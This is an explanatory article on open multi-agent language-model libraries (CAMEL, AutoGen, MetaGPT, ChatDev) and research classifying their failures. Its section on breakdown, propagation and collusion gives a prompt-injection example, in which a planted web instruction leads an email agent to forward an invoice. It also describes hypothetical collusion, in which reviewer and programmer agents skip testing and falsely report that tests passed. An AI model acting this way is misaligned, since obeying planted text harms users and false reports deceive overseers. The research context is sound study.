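# Open multi-agent libraries and research on failures of interacting language-model agents

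## What the libraries are and what counts as a failure

Open multi-agent libraries are free software packages that let a programmer have several language models work on one task by sending each other messages. Four of the best known, CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev, came out in 2023. Developers used them to build coding tools and assistants. Academics studying what goes wrong when language models work together needed systems they could take apart, alter and run again. Much of the research on failures in groups of language-model agents uses these four libraries or closely related ones.

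### From a language model to a group of agents

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It keeps nothing from one request to the next and cannot act outside the conversation, so the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a "stateless" generator of responses. An agent is a language model inside a program that gives it memory and a way to act. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its parts: a prompt with its starting instructions, a running record of the conversation, and some ability to act on an environment, usually through tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser.

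The program runs the model in a loop. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, the agent receives an observation xₜ at step t, and the program retrieves whatever seems relevant from its memory mₜ. The model reasons over the two, drafts a plan and picks an action uₜ. A tool carries out the action and returns a result oₜ. Then the program updates the memory:

mₜ₊₁ = ψ(mₜ, hₜ), where hₜ = (xₜ, uₜ, oₜ)

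Here ψ is the developer's chosen method for storing the new episode. An observation that enters at one step can therefore affect every later step, and the general scheme does not require checking whether the observation was true or where it came from. A single agent's observations are mostly the user's requests and the output of tools. In a multi-agent system, they also include messages from other language models.

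Such a system can be very small. AG2, a project that continues AutoGen, offers beginners an example with two agents that run on the same model and differ only in their prompts, which divide the work between them. One is told to write short Python scripts, and the other is told to criticise code and never write any.

Developers build these systems for a few recurring reasons. Models do better on a complex task when it is divided into simpler ones, and each of these can go to a separate agent. Each agent also has its own context, with its own instructions and record. Qi and colleagues argue that a single agent with too many duties runs into conflicts between its instructions, between its objectives, and over what to keep in its limited context. Agents can also check each other. In *AutoGen*, Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) began the case for their library by observing that chat models such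 as GPT-4 could use criticism to improve their answers, so one agent might usefully criticize another's.

In an early test, Wu and colleagues took 120 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and found that two built-in AutoGen agents beat both plain GPT-4 and ChatGPT with its own code interpreter. It is unclear how much of the gain came from conversation, since one of the two agents mainly runs the code that the other writes and sends back the output, and plain GPT-4 could not run code. By 2025 the overall evidence was less favorable, and Cemri and colleagues observe that multi-agent systems often gain very little over a single agent, or over simply sampling one model several times and keeping the best answer.

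### The four libraries

CAMEL was the first of the four to appear in print. Guohao Li and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia released it in March 2023. They wanted to see whether two chat agents, each playing a character such as a Python programmer or a stock trader, could complete a task without human guidance. They collected the resulting conversations as data on how models behave towards each other. An open research community, CAMEL-AI, formed around the project and turned the code into a general library, distributed as the Python package camel-ai.

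AutoGen began in the same month. AG2 dates the first version to 29 March 2023, when AutoGen was part of FLAML, a Microsoft library for automating machine learning, and its launch as a separate project to early October. Microsoft Research (2025) also gives October 2023 as the release date, and counted 2.7 million downloads by January 2025. The developers, at Microsoft, Pennsylvania State University and two other universities, intended AutoGen as a general-purpose toolkit in which the programmer defines the agents and programs the conversation among them. They also use the word "agent" more broadly than most, since an AutoGen agent can be backed by a person or ordinary code, provided it can receive and answer messages.

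MetaGPT and ChatDev have the narrower aim of simulating a software company. MetaGPT's developers released its code on 30 June 2023. A user types a one-line request, such as one for the puzzle game 2048, and agents in the roles of product manager, architect, project manager and engineer turn it into requirements, designs and finally a program. The developers summarize their approach as "Code = SOP(Team)", where SOP stands for standard operating procedure, the kind of written routine that human firms use. Chen Qian and colleagues described ChatDev in July 2023, and OpenBMB, an open-source community with roots at Tsinghua University in Beijing, hosts the code. ChatDev's agents include a chief executive, a chief technology officer and a programmer, who hold a series of meetings to design, write, test and document the software.

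### Where the libraries stand in 2026

The name "AutoGen" now covers several different pieces of software. On 11 November 2024 a new organisation, whose administrators included AutoGen's creators Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, announced that it would continue the project as AG2. This fork, an independent continuation of the same code, kept the original design for some time. Its developers have since replaced that design, and AG2, now at version 1.3.4, uses a central hub with several types of channel instead of the group chat that many research papers used. The original code is still maintained as AG2 Classic, but receives only security and critical bug fixes. Its version 0.14.1 dates from 30 June 2026.

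Microsoft kept its own version of AutoGen, but in October 2025 it introduced a successor, Agent Framework, which combines AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, the company's library for adding language models to business software. Microsoft (2026) announced version 1.0 on 3 April 2026 and urged AutoGen's users to migrate. According to a notice in the repository for Microsoft's *AutoGen*, the library will get no new features and its community will manage it from now on. Agent Framework also supports group chat, so a weakness that researchers found in that way of organising a conversation may well persist in the new library.

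ChatDev changed more abruptly. Version 2.0, released on 7 January 2026, is a general platform on which users set up agents for any task without writing code. OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0 Release* presents this as a deliberate move away from the virtual software company, which remains available on a separate branch. Studies of "ChatDev" from before 2026 therefore concern the older program. MetaGPT's latest release is 0.8.2, and its sample configuration names GPT-4 Turbo as the model. MetaGPT's makers launched a commercial product, MGX, on 19 February 2025 and have since turned it into Atoms, a service advertised as able to build a whole business from a description.

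### Why researchers chose open libraries

The libraries are free, so an experimenter pays only for calls to a model, and can avoid most of that expense by running an open model on a university machine. Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT and ChatDev on GPT-4o and on two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the much smaller CodeLlama-7B.

The more important reason is the trace, the full log of every message and action in one run. Someone who sees only the finished program can tell that it crashes, but needs the trace to learn that the tester noticed the fault and the programmer ignored the warning. Cemri and colleagues closely read about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and used them to build MAST, a classification of the ways in which multi-agent systems fail. They also wanted to cover commercial products and tried Manus, a closed general-purpose agent that outsiders suspect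 is a multi-agent system. Manus solved 60% of their programming tasks, but its makers do not publish complete traces, and users of such platforms often cannot tell which model is running. The group therefore left Manus out of the data and used OpenManus, an open project that imitates it.

Open code also lets outside researchers change a system and test the effect, which only the company running it can do with a closed product. Cemri and colleagues noticed that in ChatDev, a subordinate agent sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive agent had agreed. They gave the chief executive agent the last word and reran the tasks with the same model, GPT-4o, and the same user requests. The success rate rose by 9.4%.

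Researchers studied the systems they could inspect, which are mostly academic and hobbyist projects from 2023 and 2024. This sample is skewed, so it is hard to say whether commercial systems fail in the same places.

### Breakdown, propagation and collusion

Cemri and colleagues count a run as a failure when the system does not achieve the objectives of its task. This definition suits their purpose but is too narrow for the field, because a group of agents can deliver the report its user ordered and also send the user's files to a stranger. Research on these systems deals with three kinds of failure, and a definition based only on the finished task captures the first best.

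A breakdown is a run in which the task fails even though nobody intends any harm. One of the traces that Cemri and colleagues publish comes from a system they built on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. A supervisor agent had the user's login details, and a second agent operated the phone app. The phone agent had documentation that specified the username format but did not tell the supervisor, and the supervisor did not ask. Repeated login attempts failed, and so did the task, although the two agents together had all the information they needed.

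Propagation occurs when one agent passes an error or a malicious instruction to others through its normal messages. Cemri and colleagues wrote a simple example to demonstrate their labelling software. One agent needs the sum of 1 and 1, a second gives the answer as 3, and the first declares the task complete. The second agent's mistake became the system's answer only because the first accepted it. Qi and colleagues point out that in longer runs, an invented fact or a faulty tool call can pass through so many rounds that its origin is hard to find.

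Describing malicious propagation requires two terms from computer security. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce something its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. A prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and that the agent then treats as an instruction. The injected instruction need not be for anything forbidden. Forwarding a file, for example, is an ordinary request when it comes from the file's owner. Suppose one agent reads web pages and writes summaries, and another has access to the user's email. A web page contains an instruction to forward the latest invoice to a certain address. If the first agent copies the instruction into its summary, the second may act on the summary and forward the invoice without ever having opened the page.

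Collusion is coordination by some of the agents towards a goal that conflicts with the one the system was set. For example, the programmer and reviewer in a simulated software company might both earn a higher score for finishing early. They agree in their messages that the reviewer will approve the code untested, and they tell the agent in charge that all tests passed. This failure involves no lost messages or misunderstanding between the two agents.

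These failures can be hard to separate in practice. An error that spreads will often end in a breakdown, and a colluding reviewer looks just like a careless one, since both approve bad code. To show collusion, a researcher needs evidence of coordination, either in the messages or from a comparison with runs where the agents could not communicate.

### What a finding may belong to

Suppose an experiment shows that reviewer agents approve faulty programs. The cause may be the model, perhaps because GPT-4o, which the experiment used, agrees too readily. It may be the task, because a chess program can compile without error and still break the rules of chess. It may be the conversation pattern, meaning the rules that fix who speaks when, who sees what and who may end the exchange, which may give the reviewer one short look at the code and no chance to run it. Or the cause may be interaction itself,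 in which case the same failure should appear wherever one model judges what another has written. Switching to a better model removes the problem if the model is the cause, but if the cause is the conversation pattern, the mistake may continue until somebody rewrites the rules.

To separate the effects of model, task and design, an experimenter has to change one and keep the others fixed. A claim about interaction also requires testing a single agent on the same task. Much of the existing evidence doesn't meet these conditions. In the data of Cemri and colleagues, HyperAgent appears only with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only on repairs to existing software, while Magentic-One appears only with GPT-4o and only on general research questions. Any difference in how the two systems fail could come from the model, the task or the design, and the group rightly warns against ranking systems on such figures.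 They made a more controlled comparison by running MetaGPT on the same programming tasks with two models. GPT-4o produced 39% fewer of the failures they attribute to system design than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, so the model affects even those failures. The ChatDev experiment, which kept the model the same and gave the chief executive agent the final decision, shows that the pattern of interaction matters too.

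Cemri and colleagues also conjecture that better models alone will not remove these failures, because groups of capable people also fail when they are badly organised. The analogy is reasonable but does not prove the conjecture, and the models in their data date from 2025 at the latest. Researchers also cannot always repeat the early experiments. AG2's *Release History* records that version 0.14 dropped some example notebooks because they relied on unavailable or outdated models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Once a provider has withdrawn a model, a laboratory can rerun the old library only on a different one, and if the failure then disappears, the change of model is the first explanation to consider.

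## How each library makes its agents converse

The conversation pattern is the easiest of these causes to inspect, because developers write it down as prompts and code. A small task shows how differently the four libraries arrange the conversation. Suppose a user asks for a two-player Tic-Tac-Toe game that runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and the first draft lets a player mark a square the opponent already holds. The program starts, draws the board and never crashes, so finding the bug requires reading the code carefully or trying the forbidden move. To follow the research on the libraries' failures, readers need to know the original designs from 2023.

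### CAMEL: two characters, one instruction at a time

In *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), the human supplies only a rough idea and two roles. For the Tic-Tac-Toe game, the roles might be a board-game fan and a Python programmer. A separate agent, the task specifier, is prompted to be creative and rewrites the idea as a concrete task within a word limit. In one of the paper's examples, a request for a stock-trading bot became a bot that reads social media comments about a stock and trades based on their mood. A specifier could similarly add a computer opponent to Tic-Tac-Toe, and the other two agents would then take that as their task.

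The board-game fan gives the instructions and the programmer carries them out. Li and colleagues call the agent that gives instructions the "AI user", a confusing name for a language model. ChatDev's word for the same job, "instructor", is clearer. The two agents' opening prompts are nearly the same, with the roles reversed. The prompt for the assistant, the agent that carries out the instructions, contains the lines "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" It also tells the assistant to begin each answer with "Solution:" and end it with "Next request." The instructor must give one instruction at a time, under the label "Instruction:", and must not ask questions. Li and colleagues call the method inception prompting, because people write prompts only at the start and the agents prompt each other from then on.

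If Iₜ is the instruction and Sₜ the solution in round t, the record after that round is

Mₜ = {(I₀, S₀), …, (Iₜ, Sₜ)}

and the next round consists of two calls to a model:

Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ), then Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)

where U is the instructor and A the assistant. Both agents see the whole conversation. In the basic design nothing else enters it, neither the output of a program nor a comment from a human.

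The fan might first ask for a function that draws the board, then for one that places a mark. The programmer supplies the faulty version and asks for the next request. The fan can read this code and may spot the bug, but cannot run it. Li and colleagues also offer an optional critic, a person or another agent who chooses between proposed messages or comments on them. Without a critic, only the agent that requested the work judges it. Wu and colleagues, who had a rival library to promote, tried CAMEL and reported that it could not solve most problems, mainly because it could not run code. CAMEL did lack this ability at the time.

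A run normally ends when the instructor sends a single code word meaning that the task is done. The program also stops the conversation if the instructor gives no instruction for three rounds, if the assistant gives an instruction, if either agent reaches the model's length limit, or if the conversation reaches 40 messages. The cap saves money because the model rereads the whole conversation for each new message. Over n equally long messages, it reads about n²/2 messages in total, so 40 messages cost about four times as much as 20.

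Li and colleagues asked people to compare CAMEL's solutions on 100 general tasks with single answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model both agents ran on. CAMEL won 76.3% of the 453 votes and the single answers won 10.4%. However, GPT-4, a stronger model, had first condensed each CAMEL conversation into a final solution, which may explain part of CAMEL's lead.

### AutoGen: automatic replies and a group chat

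AutoGen has no fixed set of agents. Each agent keeps its own record of the messages it has sent and received. When an agent receives a message, it automatically sends back a reply unless a stopping condition holds. Each reply triggers the next, so two agents can converse without a controller.

Two built-in agents are enough to handle a request for Tic-Tac-Toe. A user proxy passes on the request, the assistant replies with a script, and the proxy runs the script and returns the output. If the output contains an error, the assistant's standing instructions are to fix the code and try again. Once the assistant judges the task complete, it replies "TERMINATE". The programmer can also limit the number of automatic replies or have the proxy prompt a person for input in every round.

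This arrangement catches crashes that CAMEL's instructor would have to spot by reading the code, but the occupied-square bug doesn't cause a crash. An automatic run may not reach the bug, because the game waits for a move that nobody types. The bug will go unnoticed unless the assistant writes a test that tries a move onto an occupied square, or a person joins and plays the game.

A programmer can also let the route depend on the conversation. One agent can pause a discussion to consult another, or the model can call a function that brings in another agent. In the group chat, a manager repeatedly picks a speaker, collects its reply and broadcasts that reply to the other agents. The manager picks the speaker by prompting a language model with the roles and the conversation so far.

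In a chat with an engineer, a critic, a code executor and a user proxy, all four would receive the faulty draft. Two runs on the same request can include different checks, depending on which agent the manager calls on next. If the manager calls on the critic, the critic reads the code before it runs. If the manager calls on the executor and the program starts without errors, the chat may end without any review.

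Wu and colleagues tried a group chat with these four members on 12 hand-written tasks. With GPT-4, the group chat solved 11 tasks and a two-agent chat solved 9. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the group chat solved 9 and the two-agent chat solved 8. When the researchers based the manager's prompt on the task instead of role-playing, the group chat's successes with GPT-4 fell from 11 to 8. With only 12 tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

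The two setups differed more in how often they failed to terminate properly. The two-agent chat failed to do so on 9 of the 12 tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 3 with GPT-4, while the group chat never failed to. Since the GPT-3.5 Turbo pair solved 8 tasks, it must have solved at least 5 of them without terminating properly.

AutoGen also lets a programmer assign a check to a separate agent. In a chess game that Wu and colleagues built, a board agent tests every move against the rules and makes the player try again after an illegal one. When they removed this agent and only told the players to make legal moves, illegal moves disrupted the game.

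In another application, one agent wrote code and a second checked that it was safe to run. Wu and colleagues compared this pair with a single agent that did both jobs, using 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe. They measured how well each setup spotted unsafe code by its F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms. The pair scored 8% higher with GPT-4 and 35% higher with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The separate checker helped the weaker model much more, and it is unclear how much it would help a current model.

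### MetaGPT: an assembly line of documents

MetaGPT's agents hand each other documents in fixed formats instead of conversing freely. Its developers compared free conversation to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes along a line, and they wanted no small talk between agents.

For Tic-Tac-Toe, the product manager would write a requirements document with goals, short user stories and features. The architect would turn this into a design that names the files, the data structures and how the parts call each other. The project manager would divide the design into tasks, and the engineer would write the code. A fifth agent, the quality assurance engineer, would then write tests and look for bugs.

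Every agent publishes its documents to a shared message pool and subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs. The architect, for example, subscribes to the requirements and has little need for the test reports. An agent starts work only when all the documents it depends on have arrived, so no manager has to choose the next speaker. The run ends when the last role finishes.

In early versions, the agents reviewed code only by reading it, and they missed errors. The developers then made the engineer agent write and run unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of the code. If a test fails, the engineer consults the requirements and the design, repairs the code and tries again, up to three times. On HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short Python problems, this testing raised the share solved at the first attempt by 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points respectively.

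Such a test could easily catch the occupied-square bug if the requirements include the rule that a player may only use an empty square. If the product manager leaves the rule out, the engineer and the tester may both faithfully follow an incomplete document.

The worked example in the MetaGPT paper illustrates this danger, perhaps by accident. The user asks for a program for drawing images, but the requirements document describes a tool that shows the colour value of any point on the screen. The architect's design is also for the colour tool and ends with the remark that the requirement is clear. The example may combine parts of two different runs. Still, an architect that works mainly from the requirements document has little reason to check it against the user's request.

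MetaGPT's assembly line also suits only the kind of work its developers intended. When Wu and colleagues gave it mathematics problems, it began to develop software for them and usually did not solve them.

### ChatDev: a chain of private conversations

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) kept the stages of a software firm but went back to conversation. Its "chat chain" divides design, coding and testing into five subtasks. Each subtask is a conversation between two agents, an instructor and an assistant, whose opening prompts follow CAMEL's method. When the two agree, the program extracts their solution and passes it on.

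Within a phase, the agents see all their messages to each other, but from earlier phases they receive only the solutions. Qian and colleagues wanted to avoid overloading the agents with old messages, but passing on only the solutions can lose information. For example, the chief executive and the product officer might agree that players may not take occupied squares. If the solution they pass on is only "a terminal game in Python", the programmer does not receive that rule.

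In the coding phase, the chief technology officer would have the programmer write the game and then fill any gaps. Next, a reviewer would read the code and suggest changes, and a tester would run it and report errors. The reviewer is more likely to find the occupied-square bug, because the tester works mainly from error messages and this bug produces none.

In code completion, review and testing, the assistant can question the instructor before it answers. If the reviewer writes that the game handles input badly, the programmer can ask which input and which function. The reviewer might then point to the move onto an occupied square, and the programmer can fix that. Qian and colleagues call this "communicative dehallucination" because they observed that vague instructions often lead a model to write incomplete or unusable code.

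Without the questions, ChatDev's quality score fell from 0.395 to 0.309 in tests with GPT-3.5. The score is the product of three numbers: the share of programs without unfinished placeholders, the share that run, and a measure of how closely the code matches the request in meaning. None of these measures whether a game follows its rules, so a Tic-Tac-Toe program with the bug could score well.

Removing the role descriptions did more damage, reducing the share of programs that ran from 88% to 58%. But a role can also conflict with the request. A programmer agent whose prompt expressed a preference for graphical interfaces wrote programs that had them, while one without a role wrote command-line programs. That preference would be a fault if the request were for a game that runs in a terminal.

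A subtask ends after two code revisions that change nothing, or after 10 rounds. Unchanged code may mean that the programmer has nothing left to fix or that it has ignored the reviewer. The run ends with the last subtask.

MetaGPT's and ChatDev's developers each found their own library better. MetaGPT's developers rated how well the programs ran on seven tasks, giving MetaGPT's an average of 3.75 out of 4 and ChatDev's 2.25. Qian and colleagues, who developed ChatDev, found that 88% of its programs ran on a set of 1,200 tasks, against 41% of MetaGPT's. The two groups used different tasks and measures, so their results don't show which conversation pattern works better.

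### The choices side by side

The four designs differ on a few points, and those differences largely determine which agent, if any, could catch the Tic-Tac-Toe bug.

| | CAMEL | AutoGen | MetaGPT | ChatDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks next | Instructor and assistant take turns | Two agents take turns; in a group chat, the manager picks | The role whose input documents are ready | The instructor and assistant of the current subtask take turns |
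| Who sees what | Both see the whole conversation | Each agent sees the messages it sent or received; in a group chat, everyone sees everything | Each role reads the documents it subscribes to | The full conversation within a phase, only solutions from earlier phases |
| Who checks | The instructor, by reading; optionally a critic | The user proxy, by running code; any checker the programmer adds | The engineer, with unit tests; then the quality assurance engineer | The reviewer, by reading; the tester, by running the program |
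| What ends the run | The instructor's code word, or a stopping rule | "TERMINATE", a limit on replies or a custom condition | The last role finishes | The last subtask finishes; each has a limit of 10 rounds |
| What could catch the occupied-square bug | An instructor that reads closely | A test or a person that tries the move; a critic, if the manager calls on it | A test, if the requirements include the rule | A reviewer that reads closely |

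### What went wrong in CAMEL's conversations

CAMEL's prompts are strict because the early conversations went wrong. Li and colleagues generated 25,000 of them with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 50 instructor roles, 50 assistant roles and 10 tasks for each pair, and described four recurring faults. In role flipping, the assistant began giving instructions and the instructor followed them. Sometimes the assistant just repeated the instruction. It also sent empty answers such as "I will do something" and then did nothing, which they called "flake replies". Some pairs kept thanking each other or saying goodbye, and Li and colleagues reported that the agents sometimes recognised they were stuck in these loops but still could not get out.

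ChatDev and other research projects borrowed the prompts. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023) used them to explore how GPT-3.5 Turbo agents cooperate and fail. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) kept the line "Never flip roles!" in its own version. When such studies find similar behaviour, the shared prompts may be part of the reason.

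Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, measured role flipping in CAMEL's published conversations by searching for two labels. An instructor's message should contain "Instruction:" and an assistant's should contain "Solution:". They counted a message with only the other agent's label as a flip, one with both labels as normal, and one with neither as an interruption. Interruptions were often apologies or words of praise.

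By this rule, 2.94% of the conversations contained a flip, and 26.12% contained an interruption. Of the conversations with an interruption, 8.22% also had a flip, which implies a flip rate of about 1.1% in the rest. The interruption came first in 88.8% of the conversations that had both.

One of their examples suggests how an interruption can lead to a flip. An agent playing an accountant told another, playing an actor, to enter some expenses into accounting software. The actor promised to do it, an empty reply because neither agent had any such software. The accountant then apologised for an error in the earlier messages and asked for the last instruction again. When the actor repeated it, the accountant answered with the label "Solution:" and the actor's own promise, almost word for word.

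Flips rarely occurred in the first six messages, and conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for all conversations. Das and colleagues concluded that the model has trouble keeping to a role over a long exchange. The averages are weak evidence for this, because longer conversations have more chances for a flip. The rarity of early flips is better evidence. The flip rate also varied up to tenfold with the instructor's occupation, and neither conversation length nor the other measure they checked could explain this variation.

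Every flip that Das and colleagues found came from the instructor, although Li and colleagues had said that the assistant was usually the one to flip. Das and colleagues suspected that confusing answers from the assistant caused the instructor to flip. CAMEL's stopping rules suggest a simpler explanation. The program let the instructor go three rounds without giving an instruction but ended a conversation as soon as the assistant gave one, so flips by the assistant may never have reached the published data. If so, 2.94% understates how often the agents left their roles.

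The string search misses an agent that takes over the other's job without using the other's label. It also counts plain copying. In a second example, an agent in the role of a social media manager repeated a zoologist's list of guest speakers, including the label, and the zoologist carried on with the task.

Newer models also drop their roles. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents abandon their own role and mirror their partner, using more than 2,500 conversations with models from several major providers. The rate varied by model and setting, reaching as high as 70%. For advanced reasoning models it was 32.8%, and more reasoning effort did not lower it.

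The mirroring appeared from about the seventh turn on, which fits the late flips in CAMEL. Its rate fell to 9% when the researchers required structured responses at chosen points. They counted a broader behaviour than a swapped label, and three of their four settings were transactions, so their rates and CAMEL's 2.94% do not form a trend.

### Why these failures need a script

An agent can flip roles only if it has been assigned one, and the same behaviour can be a failure in one library and correct in another. A question from the assistant is a fault in CAMEL only because CAMEL's rules forbid it. Li and colleagues warn that such questions can contribute to role flipping. In ChatDev the assistant asks questions by design, which Qian and colleagues call a "role reversal".

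*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, contrasts systems whose designers set up coordination through roles and protocols with groups of equal agents that must coordinate on their own. If one of these equal agents starts giving instructions, it has taken the lead. This may help or harm the group, but it does not violate any assigned role.

CAMEL's other three faults depend on a script in a wider sense that includes the rules for taking turns. Repeating an instruction is a fault in CAMEL because the assistant is supposed to use its turn to give a solution, but among equals it can be a useful way to confirm a plan. "I will do it" is an empty promise when the agent can act only by writing the answer in that same message, but an agent that can work between messages may be making a real commitment.

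The endless goodbyes can happen only if every message must get a reply. AutoGen's two-agent chat has the same rule but no invented characters, and it also often failed to stop. A better stopping rule might fix that problem, but better role descriptions probably would not.

A search for swapped labels would therefore find nothing among agents without assigned roles or turns, however badly they worked together. A researcher would have to look instead for behaviour such as copied messages, broken promises and talk that continues after the task is done.

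## How breakdowns are classified

Searching for a known failure, such as swapped labels, does not reveal other kinds of failure. Finding those requires reading whole traces, which is how MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, was developed. It sorts breakdowns into 14 failure modes, which are named, recurring ways for a run to go wrong. Several studies from 2026 use its labels, so any weakness in the labels affects those studies too.

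### From 150 traces to 14 modes

To classify faults, Cemri and colleagues used grounded theory, a social-science method in which researchers draw their categories from the material as they read it. Six people with experience of agent systems read about 150 traces from five systems: ChatDev, MetaGPT, AG2, the AppWorld agents, and HyperAgent, in which a planner directs three specialists that repair existing software. The readers wrote a short description of whatever seemed to go wrong, compared new descriptions with old ones, and stopped when further traces added nothing new. Each reader spent more than 20 hours on this.

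Such a list is useful only if different people apply it in the same way. The group measured this with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two labellers would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of yes-or-no decisions on which the labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the labellers agree only as often as expected by chance.

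Three annotators first labelled five traces with the draft list and reached a kappa of only 0.24. They rewrote definitions, split some modes, merged others and dropped a few until they agreed on all five traces. The kappa was 0.92 on five fresh traces and 0.84 on another five. Cemri and colleagues report the average of these last two rounds, 0.88, which therefore covers 10 of the 15 traces. That figure also seems to apply to a slightly longer list than the published one, because the group's released human labels use 17 modes in the second and third rounds and 14 only in a later round.

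*Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, a workshop paper that preceded MAST, listed 18 failure modes in four categories. The group later removed inefficiency, among other things, because it decided that MAST should cover only whether a system gets its task right. In one AppWorld trace, for example, the agents needed the first 10 songs of a playlist and fetched them one at a time over 10 rounds of conversation, although a single call could have returned them all. This made the run slow and expensive.

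Labeling many traces of this length by hand is too laborious, so the group used a language model to label them instead, an approach called an LLM judge. They gave OpenAI's o1 the definitions and a trace and had it answer yes or no on whether each mode occurred. Cemri and colleagues compared its answers with those of human experts on 10 traces. The kappa was 0.58 with definitions alone and 0.77 with worked examples added to the prompt. With the examples, o1 found 77% of the labels that the experts had assigned, and the experts agreed with 83% of the labels that o1 assigned.

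The o1 judge's 94% accuracy overstates its performance because most of the answers are no. Its scores imply that human annotators said yes about 16% of the time, or to roughly two modes per trace. A judge that always said no would therefore be right 84% of the time and have a kappa of zero. For o1, chance agreement is about 0.74, and (0.94 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) gives the reported kappa of 0.77. At a 16% yes rate, the 10 traces contain only about 22 yes labels. A mode that makes up 1% of all labels probably did not occur in them, so the check cannot show how well o1 recognises rare modes.

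The final dataset has 1,642 traces from seven systems, and a judge of this kind labelled them all. The two added systems are OpenManus and Magentic-One, a general-purpose team in which an orchestrator directs the other agents. The group had left both out of the original reading to test whether the list would fit systems it wasn't based on. Human annotators who applied the list to these two systems reached a kappa of 0.79.

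### What the labels mean

The table gives each mode's share of all the labels the judge assigned, both in the final version of the paper and in the April 2025 version, when the group had a little over 200 traces. Each column therefore adds up to 100%, and the figures do not show the fraction of runs in which a mode occurs.

| Failure mode | What happens | Final share | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
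| **System design** | | **about 44%** | **about 42%** |
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% | 10.98% |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent oversteps its role or takes over another's | 1.5% | 0.50% |
| 1.3 Step repetition | Agents redo a step they have already completed | 15.7% | 17.14% |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and falls back to an earlier state | 2.8% | 3.33% |
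| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise that they should stop | 12.4% | 9.82% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **about 32%** | **about 37%** |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts without good reason and loses its progress | 2.2% | 2.33% |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or missing information instead of asking | 6.8% | 11.65% |
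| 2.3 Task derailment | Agents drift away from the objective | 7.4% | 7.15% |
| 2.4 Information withholding | An agent has information that others need and does not pass it on | 0.85% | 1.66% |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% | 0.17% |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its own reasoning | 13.2% | 13.98% |
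| **Task verification** | | **about 24%** | **about 21%** |
| 3.1 Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have met the objective | 6.2% | 7.82% |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | No agent checks the result, or the check leaves something out | 8.2% | 6.82% |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | An agent checks the result and reaches the wrong verdict | 9.1% | 6.66% |

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, gave 37%, 31% and 31% on 151 traces. System design is the largest category each time, but the shares shift by several percentage points with the set of traces, and the share for failure to ask for clarification nearly halved between April and the final version. Small differences between modes are therefore not very reliable.

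Cemri and colleagues saw the fairly even spread of failures across the categories as a sign that the list is not biased towards particular designs, but the spread also depends on where they drew the lines between categories. They count reasoning-action mismatch as inter-agent misalignment, even though an agent working alone can also reason one way and act another. Without that mode, the share of inter-agent misalignment drops from 32% to 19%. They count step repetition, the most common mode, as a system design failure because they blame rigid turn-taking, but a model that loses track of its own progress would repeat steps under any turn-taking rules. To that extent, the categories reflect theories about causes, and the 44% for system design does not measure how many failures a better design would prevent.

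Individual labels also need judgement. When the Tic-Tac-Toe game accepts a move onto an occupied square, 3.2 applies if no agent tried that move, but the label should be 3.3 if a reviewer read the move-handling code and pronounced it correct. If the user's request stated the rule, 1.1 fits as well. The distinction between absent and wrong checks has also changed between versions. A diagram in the March version groups "no verification" with incorrect verification, while the published list groups it with incomplete verification.

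Cemri and colleagues regard verification as the last line of defence, and want a failure that began earlier to be classified by its origin. Otherwise every failure could be called a verification failure, since a perfect verifier would have caught it. The principle is sensible, but applying it requires the judge to find where a failure began, which is much harder than noticing that a step occurs twice.

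### One failed login, several labels

One failure can fit several labels, as in the failed phone login from AppWorld that the group uses to illustrate information withholding. The supervisor had supplied an email address as the username, but the documentation that the phone agent retrieved specifies the account's phone number. The phone agent tried the email address anyway. When the app rejected it, the phone agent told the supervisor that the login details were wrong and asked for the correct ones. Further attempts also failed.

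The phone agent could have prevented this breakdown by using the username format it had read in the documentation. Mode 2.4 applies because it never mentioned that format. Mode 2.2 applies to the supervisor, which kept going without asking what the app expected. The phone agent did ask a question, but it asked the one agent that had not seen the documentation. The repeated logins could count as 1.3. Mode 2.6 would also apply if the phone agent had noted in its reasoning that the username was a phone number, because it would then have acted against its own finding.

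Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may lack information for several reasons: another agent withheld it, the agent itself ignored it, the context was too long, or the program mismanaged the record. They see the fine-grained modes as a way to tell these cases apart. They also found correlations of up to 0.63 between individual modes and warn that an automated judge may confuse modes with similar symptoms.

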